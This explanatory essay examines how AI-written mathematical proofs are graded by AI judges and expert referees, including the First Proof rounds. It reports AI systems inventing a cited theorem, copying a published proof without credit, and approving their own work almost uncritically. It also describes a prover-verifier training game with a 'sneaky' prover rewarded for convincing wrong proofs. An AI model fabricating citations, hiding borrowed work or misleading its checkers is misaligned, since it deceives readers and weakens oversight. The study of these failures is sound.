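Expert time is scarce, so many developers now use language models to grade the output of other language models. Gonzalez and colleagues tested this by giving their AI-written proofs to seven AI judges, along with the rubric the human experts had used. The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs, while Meta's Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2%. In combinatorics, Maverick's scores were too high by an average of 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. In complex analysis, some judges were too harsh, apparently because they penalized proofs for omitting routine steps that the experts were willing to fill in.

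DeepSeek-V3's pass rate of 72.2% was the closest to the experts', but partly because its mistakes cancelled out. Out of every 100 proofs, the experts passed about 68. DeepSeek-V3 passed about 13 of the 32 they failed and failed about 8 of the 68 they passed, so it disagreed with them on about 21 proofs even though its total was off by only 4 or 5. GPT-5.2 Pro, which Gonzalez and colleagues considered the best judge, still passed 38% of the proofs that the experts had failed. A stricter rubric barely changed how well its scores matched the experts'. All seven judges missed that the crucial step in one algebra proof assumed what it was supposed to show.

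Even a judge this lenient can save readers time. The published rates imply that GPT-5.2 Pro passed about 91% of the proofs that the experts passed. If it performed equally well on a set of papers of which one in ten was correct, about 21% of the papers it passed would be correct. With $h = 10$, a reader would then spend about 47 hours per correct result instead of 100. The reader would miss a few correct papers and would still have to check all the papers that passed.

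Those judges are about a year old, and newer models write far better proofs, but a model that solves problems well can still grade solutions poorly. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, mention a Gemini model that reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 Olympiad but graded Olympiad proofs with only 50% accuracy. They improved the grading by having a model first rewrite the proof as short modules, each with its assumptions, its conclusion and an argument in ordinary language, and then check each module separately. In a test on 100 mathematics papers containing 109 errors that the papers' authors had later corrected, this method found more of the errors, with fewer false alarms, than asking the same model about the whole paper.

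These tests all measure correctness, and AI judges have done worse when asked for a broader opinion. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 60 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, another machine-learning conference. The AI scores had a correlation of only 0.15 with the human scores, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, but 0.49 with each other. They were also much higher, averaging 7.3 for a GPT model and 6.1 for Claude, compared with 4.3 for the human reviewers.

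Baumann and colleagues then had a language model rewrite the papers without doing any new science, which raised the AI reviewers' scores by 0.45 on average. The scores were supposed to reflect the research as well as the writing, but authors could raise them without improving their results. The increase might be fair if the scores measured only the writing, since the rewriting may have made some papers clearer.

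On the safety proposals in TASTE, the best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the researchers' choices 60% of the time, compared with the estimated 77% for humans. Most models did about as well as chance, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best on general tests of AI agents. Some models changed their estimates by up to 25 percentage points when Baig and colleagues swapped the order of the two proposals. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. On the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions, Fable 5 was right 69% of the time. If that figure comes from the same runs as the 60%, Fable 5 got only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs right.

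A reader of the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had a proper chance, since the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal and Fable 5 wrote little and couldn't search the web. The sample was also only 92 pairs, so the margin of error for each model is about 10 percentage points. *TASTE* is therefore weak evidence about which model is best, and it gives no reason to trust any of them to choose between proposals for a researcher.

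AI models look stronger when they are judged by experimental results instead of expert opinion. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave AI models and 24 human experts open-ended problems in AI research. Each model decided which experiments to run, and a separate coding agent ran them. The best model, Opus 5.5, reached the same score as the best human attempt with less than half the computing time. This doesn't contradict TASTE, because choosing the next experiment on a given problem is a narrower task than deciding which problem deserves attention. But it suggests that a low score for agreeing with experts may partly reflect the experts' own disagreements.

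### What a fair comparison needs

A comparison between AI systems and human researchers should give both the same task, which is hard to arrange. Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) report in *RMA* that their system of mathematical agents solved 8 of 10 problems from First Proof and 42.5% of a set of harder problems, and verified 213 of 300 statements in Lean. They warn that comparisons with other systems depend on how much computing each one used and how its evaluators graded it. Comparing a system that ran for a weekend with a mathematician who worked for a year would raise the same problem.

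The judges should also not know which texts humans wrote. Removing the names isn't enough if AI writing has a recognizable style, so the judges should guess whether a human or an AI wrote each text, and the results should include how often they guessed correctly. The pool should include human work to show what an ordinary score is. Human reviewers gave the ICLR papers an average score of 4.3 out of 10, so the same score for an AI paper would not necessarily mean it had failed. The human texts should be at the same stage as the AI texts, because a published paper has usually benefited from referees' comments and months of revision, while an AI system's first draft has not.

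Any measure of usefulness and readability has to count failures. If a company generates 50 papers and shows the judges the best two, it has measured its own ability to select papers. Readers who receive all 50 would have a very different experience, which the ratio $h/p$ captures. The measure also has to account for human help. Khanna, Putterman and Song simplified and clarified GPT-6.2 Astra's work on spanning trees before they posted it, so their paper's readability is weak evidence of how well the model writes.

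### A bet on top-journal quality

Litt and Tamay Besiroglu, a cofounder of the AI company Mechanize, tried to turn the question into a concrete criterion. In March 2025 they bet on whether AI could write number theory papers as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics* by March 2030. Besiroglu (2025) set out the terms on a prediction market, *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k*. The AI must do new research without detailed mathematical guidance and spend no more than $100,000 on computing per paper. Litt explained that the budget was a rough estimate of what it costs for a top mathematician to write such a paper.

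Litt bet against AI and offered odds of 3 to 1, which makes sense only if he thought its chance of success was below 25%. Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) reports that by February 2026 he expected to lose. In April, before the major results of that autumn, traders on the market put the chance at 63%.

The bet generally requires a repeatable ability, but Litt said a single achievement on the scale of proving the Riemann hypothesis should also count if the AI did it autonomously. Alpöge worked with Claude on his proof, so it is debatable whether the AI did it autonomously. Litt has to decide, although he has a stake in the outcome, and has said he would lean towards Besiroglu in an unclear case.

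Even if Besiroglu clearly won his bet, that would not show that AI papers are easy to read. The *Annals of Mathematics* published Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture after its referees had given up on checking all of it.

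## How do expert referees grade AI proofs in controlled tests?

Most AI results in mathematics reach the public as announcements, which makes it hard to tell how often the systems succeed. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* lists five things that are usually missing, four of them from Tao's congress lecture. Companies announce successes but not failures. They often don't say what the work cost or how much mathematicians helped, and readers can't easily tell how much of a solution was already in the literature. Different models rarely attempt the same problems.

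A group of research mathematicians runs First Proof, a series of tests that avoids most of these gaps. The organizers collect problems that mathematicians have solved but not published, and give them to AI systems. They did this in February, June and October 2026, with stricter rules each time. In the last two rounds, expert referees read every solution and also assessed how well it was written and whether it credited earlier work.

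### February: ten questions and a message board

Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof*, posted ten questions from their own research. Most came from lemmas in larger papers, and many weren't important enough to publish on their own. The team had proved each one in about five pages or less and kept the proofs encrypted until February 13. AI systems are good at searching the literature and at restating a question in another form, so if a proof had been online, nobody could have told whether a system had solved the problem or looked it up.

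The organizers did not consider this a benchmark because it had only ten questions and no set rules for grading. A question can have several correct proofs or counterexamples, so an expert has to read each submission to judge whether it is right, rather than just compare it with the organizers' own proof.

Anyone could take part in First Proof. OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten questions and reported in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. In *Takeaways from the First-Proof Trenches*, Armstrong, Kempe and Munos count two questions as "AI-solved", though an audit was still under way when they wrote.

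Mathematicians discussed the solutions on an online message board, but Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reports that some solutions were "nearly impossible to vet for correctness". The models of that time tended to write proofs whose errors were hard to find, and the volunteers on the board did not have to finish reading a proof or decide whether it was correct.

It was also unclear how much of the work the AI systems had done. The rules forbade mathematical help from people, but nobody enforced them, and according to Scientific American, several submissions seemed to come from weeklong dialogues that mathematicians had checked. The estimate that OpenAI's and Google's systems each proved about half of the lemmas is therefore based on informal agreement among the people who looked at the proofs.

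### June: four grades for 39 proofs

For the second batch, the organizers ran the systems themselves and recruited referees. They asked mathematicians for unpublished results whose proofs took at most eight pages and needed a nonstandard idea (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). Each contributor registered in advance what was new in the proof and how hard it had been to find. One expert refereed each human proof for clarity and correctness, and some contributors then revised theirs.

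The organizers also tried the candidate problems on several public models, with a 30-minute limit. They dropped one problem because a model immediately reduced it to a known result, and another, at its author's request, because a model had found a paper that quickly led to the answer. None of these models solved any of the ten remaining problems, so the final set was probably harder for AI systems than ten lemmas picked at random.

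Four systems took part. OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro received a single prompt for each problem. The others were university harnesses: ProofCouncil from ETH Zurich and Aarhus, the Moonshot Harness from UCLA (Tao was one of its principal investigators), and Momus from Princeton. The organizers ran them all on machines they rented, with one attempt, 24 hours and no human interaction. ProofCouncil lost one problem to an error in OpenAI's service, which left 39 solutions to grade. A fault also corrupted Momus's run, so its results are weak evidence of what that harness can do.

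Thirty referees, three for each problem, met at Harvard for two days. The editors gave the solutions animal names to hide which system had written them. Two or three referees read each solution and chose one of four grades: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or rejection. The first two grades counted as passes. A solution with an error needed only minor revisions if the referee thought a specialist could be trusted to fix the error without anyone checking the correction.

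| System | Flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Princeton Momus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

The referees passed 17 of the 39 solutions, judging five of those essentially flawless, and seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. ProofCouncil passed one more problem than ChatGPT 5.5 Pro at 27 times the cost, and it might well have passed another if the error had not occurred.

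These grades mostly measure correctness. The organizers told referees that a correct and comprehensible proof should be graded no lower than "minor revisions", however bad its exposition or citations. A solution could therefore pass even if no journal would print it as written.

The First Proof referees mostly agreed on correctness. They split over whether to pass a solution in only one of 39 cases, according to the individual votes reproduced in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The NeurIPS committees, by comparison, disagreed about roughly a quarter of their papers. The First Proof referees had an easier job, since a proof usually either works or doesn't, and they could ask each other mathematical questions during the meeting. Of their 28 votes for minor revisions, 17 were about citations in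 proofs whose mathematics the referee accepted.

#### The problems that went well

ProofCouncil's solution to a problem about a stochastic partial differential equation impressed the referees most. The equation describes a quantity that spreads along a line like heat while random noise disturbs it, with an extra push that acts only where the quantity is exactly zero. The question was whether such a system can have more than one long-run statistical equilibrium. The push is too irregular for the classical methods, and the three mathematicians who contributed the problem had needed four to five weeks to prove that the system has at most one equilibrium.

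ProofCouncil used a recent tool, Khoa Lê's stochastic sewing lemma, to bound the total effect of the push. It could then treat the push as a small disturbance of the ordinary noisy heat equation, whose equilibrium mathematicians already understand, and finish the proof with a fairly standard argument. This route differed from the contributors' and gave a somewhat stronger intermediate result. All three referees rated the proof essentially flawless, but they wanted the text to explain why the key lemma mattered before proving it, define some of its notation, and cite Lê's paper where it used the sewing lemma.

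ChatGPT 5.5 Pro also claimed a complete proof of this result, but the proof was wrong. It cited a theorem as though it covered every starting state, when the theorem covers all except a set with probability zero. The difficulty of the problem lay in those exceptions. The organizers thought a non-expert would have trouble finding the error.

One probability problem was more open-ended. Independent coins each come up heads with probability $p$, and each has a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. For which $p$ is the total weight of the heads at least $p$ with probability at least $p$? The contributors had shown that this always holds when $p$ is at most $10^{-46}$, by connecting it to a known conjecture about sums. ProofCouncil missed that connection. It proved the inequality for $p = 1/k$ and, when $k \ge 6$, for $p = 2/k$, and found counterexamples for every $p$ between 1/3 and 1 except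 1/2. Neither answer is complete, but the referees accepted ProofCouncil's as new, and the contributors could presumably use some of it.

#### The problem that defeated every system

No system made substantial progress on a metric geometry problem about maps between four-dimensional boxes that never increase the area of a surface. ProofCouncil spent $951, got part of the way, and clearly stated that its solution was incomplete. The UCLA harness proved a weaker theorem that follows from standard facts. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove, attributing it to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who contributed the problem, but that paper contains no such theorem.

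Momus started from two false inequalities, and a referee showed in one line why they had to be false. Multiplying every length in the problem by $c$ multiplies the left side of each inequality by $c^4$ and the right side by $c^5$. The right side is therefore larger once the boxes are big enough, so an inequality that requires the left side to be larger can't hold at every size.

Guth needed about two weeks for this result as a postdoc, working on it a third of the time. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy spent four or five months on the work that led to their lattice problem, which ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved for $11. The time a person needed was evidently a poor guide to what the systems could do.

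#### Borrowing without credit

The second problem came from Richard Schwartz, who had settled an old question about Möbius bands, the loops made by giving a strip of paper a half twist and joining its ends. He proved in a 2025 *Annals of Mathematics* paper that the strip must be more than $\sqrt{3}$ times as long as it is wide. For First Proof, he asked for the same number in a setting where triangles can stretch and shrink, so that nobody could just quote his theorem.

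Three systems solved the problem, all by translating Schwartz's proof into the new setting. ProofCouncil followed his paper line by line in places and kept his terminology and his letters for the parts of the diagram, but never cited him. The UCLA harness cited two older authors on Möbius bands but not Schwartz. One referee, evidently Schwartz, wrote that it was "pretty shocking that mine is not" cited. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro mentioned the paper only as background to the other half of its proof.

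A journal would probably have rejected ProofCouncil's solution immediately if a person had submitted it, and Abouzaid and colleagues say that referees would have flagged such work for plagiarism. Here all three solutions passed with minor revisions, since adding a reference is easy. That is reasonable for testing what the systems can prove. But the referees caught the borrowing because they already knew Schwartz's paper. A reader from a neighboring field would have credited the system with Schwartz's idea and would not have known about his paper, which has diagrams and a fuller explanation.

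#### Remarks on the writing

Referees could give a proof top marks and still dislike reading it. All three referees rated both correct solutions of the lattice problem essentially flawless, but one found the UCLA version hard to check line by line, and another described ChatGPT's as the known argument "with the conceptual underpinnings stripped out". On a topology problem, the referees agreed that the UCLA harness's proof was correct but did not meet publication standards. It was far too long and repeatedly used the word "admissible" without defining it.

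One referee also praised ProofCouncil's solution of the same topology problem as the "closest facsimile" to something a mathematician might write. ProofCouncil's attempt at a problem on von Neumann algebras fell short of a pass and needed major revisions, but a referee estimated that an expert could fix everything in two days to a week. Referees repeatedly complained that solutions spelled out routine steps in detail and hurried over the hard ones.

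### October: separate scores for writing and credit

In the third batch, referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately instead of giving one combined grade, so bad writing was no longer hidden within a passing grade. The human proofs could now be up to 12 pages long. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists five systems, each of which again had one attempt and 24 hours.

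| System | What it was | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | Academic harness, mainly on GPT-6 Astra | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI model, one prompt per problem | 7 |
| MerLean | Academic harness on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Anthropic harness on Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Harness on Kimi K3, whose weights anyone can download | 0 |

Each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system. GPT-6 Astra's run cost $36, ProofCouncil's $1,888 and Humanize's about $2,000, according to First Proof (2026). Every Humanize solution contained major errors, and reviewers found its model generally less capable than the best closed model of December 2025.

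A harness can evidently hurt as well as help. MerLean used GPT-6 Astra and solved three fewer problems than Astra did alone. ProofCouncil solved three problems that Astra missed, but missed one that Astra solved. If the two were equally good, ProofCouncil would do at least this well on those four problems about 31% of the time (5/16) by chance, so its lead of 9 to 7 is only weak evidence that it is better.

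#### When it pays to answer

The organizers introduced negative scores to encourage systems to leave a problem blank if they couldn't solve it. Suppose that a correct proof earns 1, a wrong one −1 and a blank 0. A system that gives its proof a probability $p$ of being correct can expect to score

$$p \cdot 1 + (1-p)(-1) = 2p - 1,$$

which is positive only if $p$ is greater than 1/2.

The actual rule was less rigid. As Jiang and colleagues explain in their survey, referees scored correctness on a scale whose average could fall below zero for a wrong proof, while a blank or an openly partial result scored zero. The scale ran from −1 to 1, and an average of at least 0.5 counted as solved, which left room for small errors. If a good proof typically earns $a$ and a bad one loses $b$, submitting pays when

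$$p > \frac{b}{a+b}.$$

If a good proof with a few slips would score 0.8 and a bad one −1, a system should submit only if it is more than 56% confident that its proof is good. If a good proof would score 1 and a bad one −0.5, the threshold falls to one third.

Negative scoring also makes sense from a reader's point of view. Say a correct proof is worth $V$ hours to a reader and takes $h$ hours to check. The reader gains $V - h$ hours if the proof is correct and loses $h$ if it isn't. The gain and loss are equal when $V = 2h$, so scores of 1 and −1 amount to assuming that a correct proof is worth twice the time needed to check it. A proof that is very hard to read has a larger $h$, so a system should be more confident that it is correct before giving it to anyone.

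Siege was the clearest case of a system declining to answer. It left five problems blank and solved three of the five it submitted. Its 60% success rate on problems it had chosen itself was below Astra's 70% on the whole set. Other systems solved all five problems that Siege left blank, so Siege was cautious but not especially good at recognizing its own errors. However, two misses are too few to say much about its judgment in general.

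#### Correct proofs with bad scores

GPT-6 Astra cited the literature adequately in four of its ten solutions, and ProofCouncil in seven. Since Astra solved seven problems and ProofCouncil nine, at least three of Astra's correct proofs and two of ProofCouncil's had inadequate citations. Both did better than ChatGPT 5.5 Pro in June, when referees found citation problems in nine of its ten solutions, including the invented theorem.

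ProofCouncil's exposition was weaker. It received full marks for exposition on four problems, but the average exposition score was negative for a third of its responses. Only one of its ten solutions failed on correctness, so at least two of the badly written ones were correct. Under June's single grade, these would have passed, and readers would have found out about the bad writing only from the referee reports.

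First Proof says ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than in the previous batch. The referees passed six of ProofCouncil's solutions in June, so its figure apparently counts the problem it lost to the technical error then. Jiang and colleagues warn in their survey against pooling the two batches, because both the problems and the scoring changed. The models improved between June and October, but two different sets of ten problems can't show by how much.

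### No human proofs in the pool

The referees never graded human proofs alongside the AI ones. In June, a single referee had read each human proof during selection, and the contributors had time to revise. October worked the same way. The human proofs went through a first round of refereeing when the organizers chose the problems, and only the AI solutions went to the scoring panel. A negative exposition score for ProofCouncil therefore can't be compared with a human score, and nobody knows how many of the contributors' first drafts would have scored below zero.

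The anonymity didn't help with this comparison either, because it hid only which system had written a solution. The referees knew that they were reading AI work, and one of them mentioned "another, similar, AI solution" in a June report. Low expectations of machine writing may lead a referee to mark a solution down or to be pleasantly surprised by it.

The June reports contain one direct comparison with ordinary human writing. On a problem in computability theory, the organizers described ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's exposition as good, and perhaps slightly above average for a human solution. The same solution did not cite a closely related technique that the referees considered essential background. One remark about one solution is weak evidence, but it suggests that the best AI exposition was already within the human range in June.

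No mathematician took the test, so it couldn't establish Nature's claim that the June systems hadn't matched the problem-solving skills of top mathematicians. The contributors' own results can't serve as a human score, because they chose problems they already had proofs for, though the proof in probability covered only part of the question. A mathematician with 24 hours for all ten problems, most of them far from their own field, would presumably have done much worse than ProofCouncil. A fairer comparison would be with a team of specialists who each had a few weeks, which First Proof hasn't tried.

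The problems were also unusual. Contributors picked them from work they had already finished, and each had a proof short enough for a referee to read in a sitting or two. An AI system working on an open problem has no guarantee that a short proof exists. FrontierMath Erdős, which Adamczewski and Bloom built from 68 problems that were still open in August, tests this harder case. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3%), and four other models solved none. Lean checks the answers, so the results don't show how well the proofs are written. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) instead samples conjectures at random, so the contributors' taste doesn't affect the selection.

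With only ten problems, luck can also affect the score a lot. If the problems were a random sample from a large pool of similar ones, a score of 9 out of 10 would be compatible with a true success rate between about 60% and 98%, and a score of 7 out of 10 with one between about 40% and 89%. The organizers can't reuse old problems to get a bigger sample, because the answers are online once they publish the results.

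Other researchers can still run their systems on the published problems, but they have to find their own judges. Jiang and colleagues built a harness called Ansatz and counted ten passes on the June problems, including one partial result, and nine full solutions in October. An AI verifier inside Ansatz accepted these proofs, and no expert has graded the October ones. Jiang and colleagues say their counts aren't comparable to the referees' scores.

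In one experiment, the AI agents that wrote the arguments also reviewed them, and they rejected only 3 of 831 submissions. A separate AI verifier then re-examined 206 of the accepted submissions and rejected 20. Those 206 weren't a random sample, so the 10% rejection rate can't be extended to the rest, but the results show that the agents' reviews of their own work can't replace independent refereeing.

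First Proof also tests only the last stage of research, after someone has found the right question and the concepts needed to state it. Abouzaid and colleagues consider the earlier stages at least as important and say they have no concrete proposal for testing them. For example, Sucharit Sarkar, who contributed the topology problem in the June set, wrote that the novelty lay in the definition of the object, and that he and his coauthors found the answer within a few hours once they had the definition. All four systems answered the question correctly, but Sarkar's team had already supplied that definition.

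## Why are AI-written proofs hard to read, and can this be fixed?

The First Proof referees complained that AI systems spelled out routine steps and hurried over the hard ones. Idrissi (2026) describes the same habit in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, in texts where each paragraph looks reasonable but the whole goes nowhere. They spend several paragraphs on elementary details and mention the key point only in passing. Idrissi, a mathematician at Université Paris Cité, makes this criticism as a frequent user of language models who is happy to let them suggest the main idea of a proof.

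### The usual faults

Tao acknowledges that the spelling, grammar and formatting of AI proofs are nearly flawless. But he says the proofs lack things a human author would normally put on the first page, such as an overview of the argument and an explanation of how the result relates to earlier work. Without these, a reader can't easily decide whether the proof is worth reading.

A good overview can be very short. In August 2026, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster used AI tools in their work on the Navier–Stokes problem. Gamburd (2026) recounts in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* that Buckmaster explained the main ideas to Tao in a half-hour phone call. OpenAI's proof about the same equations arrived in September and was 166 pages long. When Gamburd wrote shortly afterwards, no one was known to have read all of it.

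Polished writing can also hide mistakes. Idrissi worries about an extra assumption, or a theorem applied where it doesn't hold, surrounded by a lot of sensible mathematics. Other AI papers put readers off immediately. The Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes Melissa Lee of Monash University, whose senior colleague tried to read OpenAI's solution to one of his favorite problems. He told her that it "would have gone straight into the bin" if he had received it as a journal editor.

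A small example shows most of these faults. Paul Erdős liked to ask young mathematicians to prove that, among any $n+1$ different whole numbers from 1 to $2n$, one divides another. Here is an invented proof in the style that readers complain about:

> Let $S$ be a set of $n+1$ numbers from 1 to $2n$, where $n \ge 1$. Every $x$ in $S$ is a positive integer. If $x$ is even, divide it by 2, and repeat. Each division gives a smaller positive integer, so the process stops, and it stops at an odd number $m$. Hence $x = 2^a m$, where $a \ge 0$ counts the divisions. Since $m \le x \le 2n$ and $m$ is odd, $m$ is one of $1, 3, \dots, 2n-1$. This list has $n$ entries, because its $k$th entry is $2k-1$. Applying the pigeonhole principle to the values of $m$ completes the proof.

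The proof is correct, but it spends three sentences on the fact that halving a number eventually stops and leaves the whole idea to the last line. A rewritten version might go like this:

> A well-known problem of Erdős is to prove that any $n+1$ distinct numbers from 1 to $2n$ include two where one divides the other. We sort the numbers from 1 to $2n$ into $n$ groups so that, of any two numbers in a group, the smaller divides the larger. Any $n+1$ numbers must then include two from the same group. The difficulty is finding the groups. To form them, we start from each odd number and keep doubling, up to $2n$. For $n = 5$, this gives {1, 2, 4, 8}, {3, 6}, {5, 10}, {7} and {9}. Every number is an odd number times a power of 2, so it belongs to exactly one group, and there are $n$ groups because there are $n$ odd numbers below $2n$. Pairing neighbors (1 with 2, 3 with 4, and so on) also gives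 $n$ groups, but it fails because 3 does not divide 4.

Someone grading only for correctness would give both versions full marks, but a reader of the second knows what the groups are for and could look for similar groups in another problem.

### Natural friction

The remark about pairing neighbors records a failed attempt and shows the reader that choosing the groups is the step to think about, though the proof doesn't logically need it. Tao calls such traces of difficulty "natural friction". In a human paper, they include an apologetic remark, an unusually careful lemma, a change of notation, or a paragraph that the author has obviously rewritten several times. Tao distinguishes them from artificial friction, such as typos and awkward phrasing, which helps nobody. He thinks that heavy polishing by an AI system can remove both kinds and leave a text that is easy to read but hard to learn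 from, because the hard steps look like the routine ones.

Tao's example is a 1991 paper by the analyst Jean Bourgain, which he covered in frustrated notes as a young man. By working through such papers, he learned how Bourgain thought, and he eventually sought them out. But Tao was an exceptionally able reader, and many others must have given up on Bourgain and learned nothing. There is better evidence from a study in which students liked the spoken commentary in the Loughborough e-Proofs but remembered less afterwards. That experiment added help instead of removing obstacles from the text, but it does show that an easier text can teach less.

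It may be hard to make AI-written proofs show readers where the difficulties lie. A model could easily learn to write "this step is delicate", but the remark helps only if people find that step delicate. The First Proof problems showed that what is hard for a model can be very different from what is hard for people, so even an accurate record of a model's difficulties might direct readers to the wrong parts of a proof.

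### Starting from the definitions

Most of these complaints are impressions. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, tried to measure the style of AI proofs by having three models prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements*. For each proposition, the model could cite Euclid's definitions, axioms and earlier propositions, but it didn't see his proof. Li and colleagues then compared the models' citations with those in Thomas Heath's English edition.

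They measured the overlap between two sets of citations, $A$ and $B$, as the number of items in both divided by the number in either:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

The AI models often rebuilt an argument from basic facts when a later theorem would have been enough, which Li and colleagues describe as building "from the ground up". About 40% of Claude Opus 4.6's citations were to definitions and axioms, compared with 13% of Heath's. Two runs of Opus 4.6 had an average overlap of about 0.68, but a run and Heath's text had only about 0.37. The AI proofs were also longer, averaging 568 words for Opus 4.6, 702 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 375 for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 314 for Heath's.

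Part of the gap is probably due to the models having to list everything they used, while Heath leaves many definitions and axioms unstated. An AI judge also found that about two thirds of the Opus proofs followed the same line of argument as Euclid's at a different level of detail. But the listing requirement can't explain the whole gap, because the models also cited theorems from further back.

Working from the definitions doesn't always make a proof worse. By Proposition 18 of Book V, if $a:b = c:d$, then $(a+b):b = (c+d):d$. Heath's proof is by contradiction and uses three earlier theorems. The AI proof instead uses Euclid's definition of equal ratios, under which $a:b = c:d$ if, for all positive whole numbers $m$ and $n$, comparing $ma$ with $nb$ gives the same result (greater, equal or less) as comparing $mc$ with $nd$.

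A short, direct proof compares $m(a+b)$ with $nb$. If $m \ge n$, then $m(a+b)$ is always greater than $nb$, and $m(c+d)$ is likewise greater than $nd$. If $m < n$, subtracting $mb$ from both sides leaves $ma$ and $(n-m)b$, which by assumption compare in the same way as $mc$ and $(n-m)d$. This proof also avoids a known weakness in Euclid's version, which assumes without proof that a magnitude with a certain ratio exists. Li and colleagues suspect that the ground-up style makes proofs harder to read, but they didn't test this on readers, and here the AI's approach seems at least as good.

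### Possible causes

Developers improve a model's proofs largely through reinforcement learning. The model writes several attempts at each problem, a grader scores them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Good exposition develops only if it affects the score. *QED-Nano* (2026) describes training a small model to write proofs, with another small language model, chosen partly for its speed, grading each attempt against a rubric. When Lean does the grading, exposition doesn't affect the score. *Proof-Refactor* (2026) points out that a formal proof is rewarded mainly for compiling, meaning that Lean accepts it.

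There is some direct evidence that this kind of specialization weakens a model's ability to explain. *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback* (2026) reports that two leading specialized provers, Goedel and Kimina, had lost much of their ability to write meaningful prose. A model trained only to repair broken proofs fixed 31.2% of them on the first try, compared with 27.4% when it also learned to explain the errors. Another model repaired substantially more proofs when it received these explanations.

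Companies train chat models partly on people's ratings of their answers, so Gamburd's claim that a reader's verdict "is not a reward at all" is too strong for those models. But few raters can follow a research proof, and those who can follow one often disagree about its quality, so the training signal for good mathematical writing is much weaker than the signal for correctness.

Mathematicians haven't provided a strong signal for clear exposition either. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis complains that they reward whoever proves the hardest theorem and count expository work against its author. He quotes Hardy's remark that exposition is "work for second-rate minds". So a model that learns from the literature learns from authors who had little incentive to explain their proofs clearly. These incentives might account for a shortage of good examples, but they can't explain faults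 peculiar to AI, because human authors work under them too.

The false starts are more likely missing because the model's reasoning is hidden. A model may try many approaches before it writes its answer, but the companies that sell the best models usually show users only a summary of this work. Peter Woit's *A Modest Proposal*, written the day after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, objects that such announcements come with no information about how the system found the proof. Without that information, a mathematician could not write a proper account of the discovery.

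Finally, users may not ask for explanations. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, using 382 competition problems. AI judges compared correct solutions for how much calculation they needed and how easy they were to follow. To measure conciseness, the researchers had a model shorten each solution as far as it could without changing the argument, then compared the two lengths. Gemini 3.1 Pro's solutions were on average 3.5 times as long as the shortened versions.

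Prompts could change all of these qualities, often with a moderate drop in correctness, but each model largely kept its own style. When Li and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra to prefer later, established propositions, the effect was negligible. A better prompt can probably shorten a proof or add an overview, but it doesn't seem to change which facts the model builds on.

### Training a model to convince a weaker one

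The best evidence that training causes bad writing comes from an experiment that changed the training and then tested human readers. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues first trained an OpenAI model on grade-school math problems, rewarding only correct answers. The model became much more accurate. Its solutions also got longer, because it solved each question in several ways, and eventually they became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right. Human contractors had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct. They reliably judged solutions from before the training, but were slower and less accurate with solutions from later in the training.

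Kirchner and colleagues then tried a different method, based on a game between a strong model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. It works in rounds:

1. The researchers train the verifier on correct and incorrect solutions to the same problems, so that it learns to score the correct ones higher.
2. They train the prover in two roles. With a "helpful" prompt, it earns the most for correct solutions that convince the verifier. With a "sneaky" prompt, it earns the most for incorrect solutions that convince the verifier.
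3. They train a new verifier on a mixture that includes the prover's latest solutions, and repeat the process.

The sneaky role is meant to expose the verifier's weaknesses. Without it, the verifier could learn to give a high score to anything that looked like a typical correct solution.

The reward that worked best starts from the verifier's score for a solution, minus the average score for the prover's attempts at the same problem in that role. If this difference is $V$, the reward is

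$$R = \begin{cases} V & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and the solution fits the role,}\\ -V & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and it does not,}\\ -1 & \text{if } V \le 0. \end{cases}$$

The helpful prover earns 2 points for a correct solution with $V = 2$ and loses 2 points for an equally convincing wrong one. It also loses 1 point for a correct solution that the verifier finds less convincing than average. This penalty gives it an incentive to write clearly, which is missing when a model is rewarded only for its answer.

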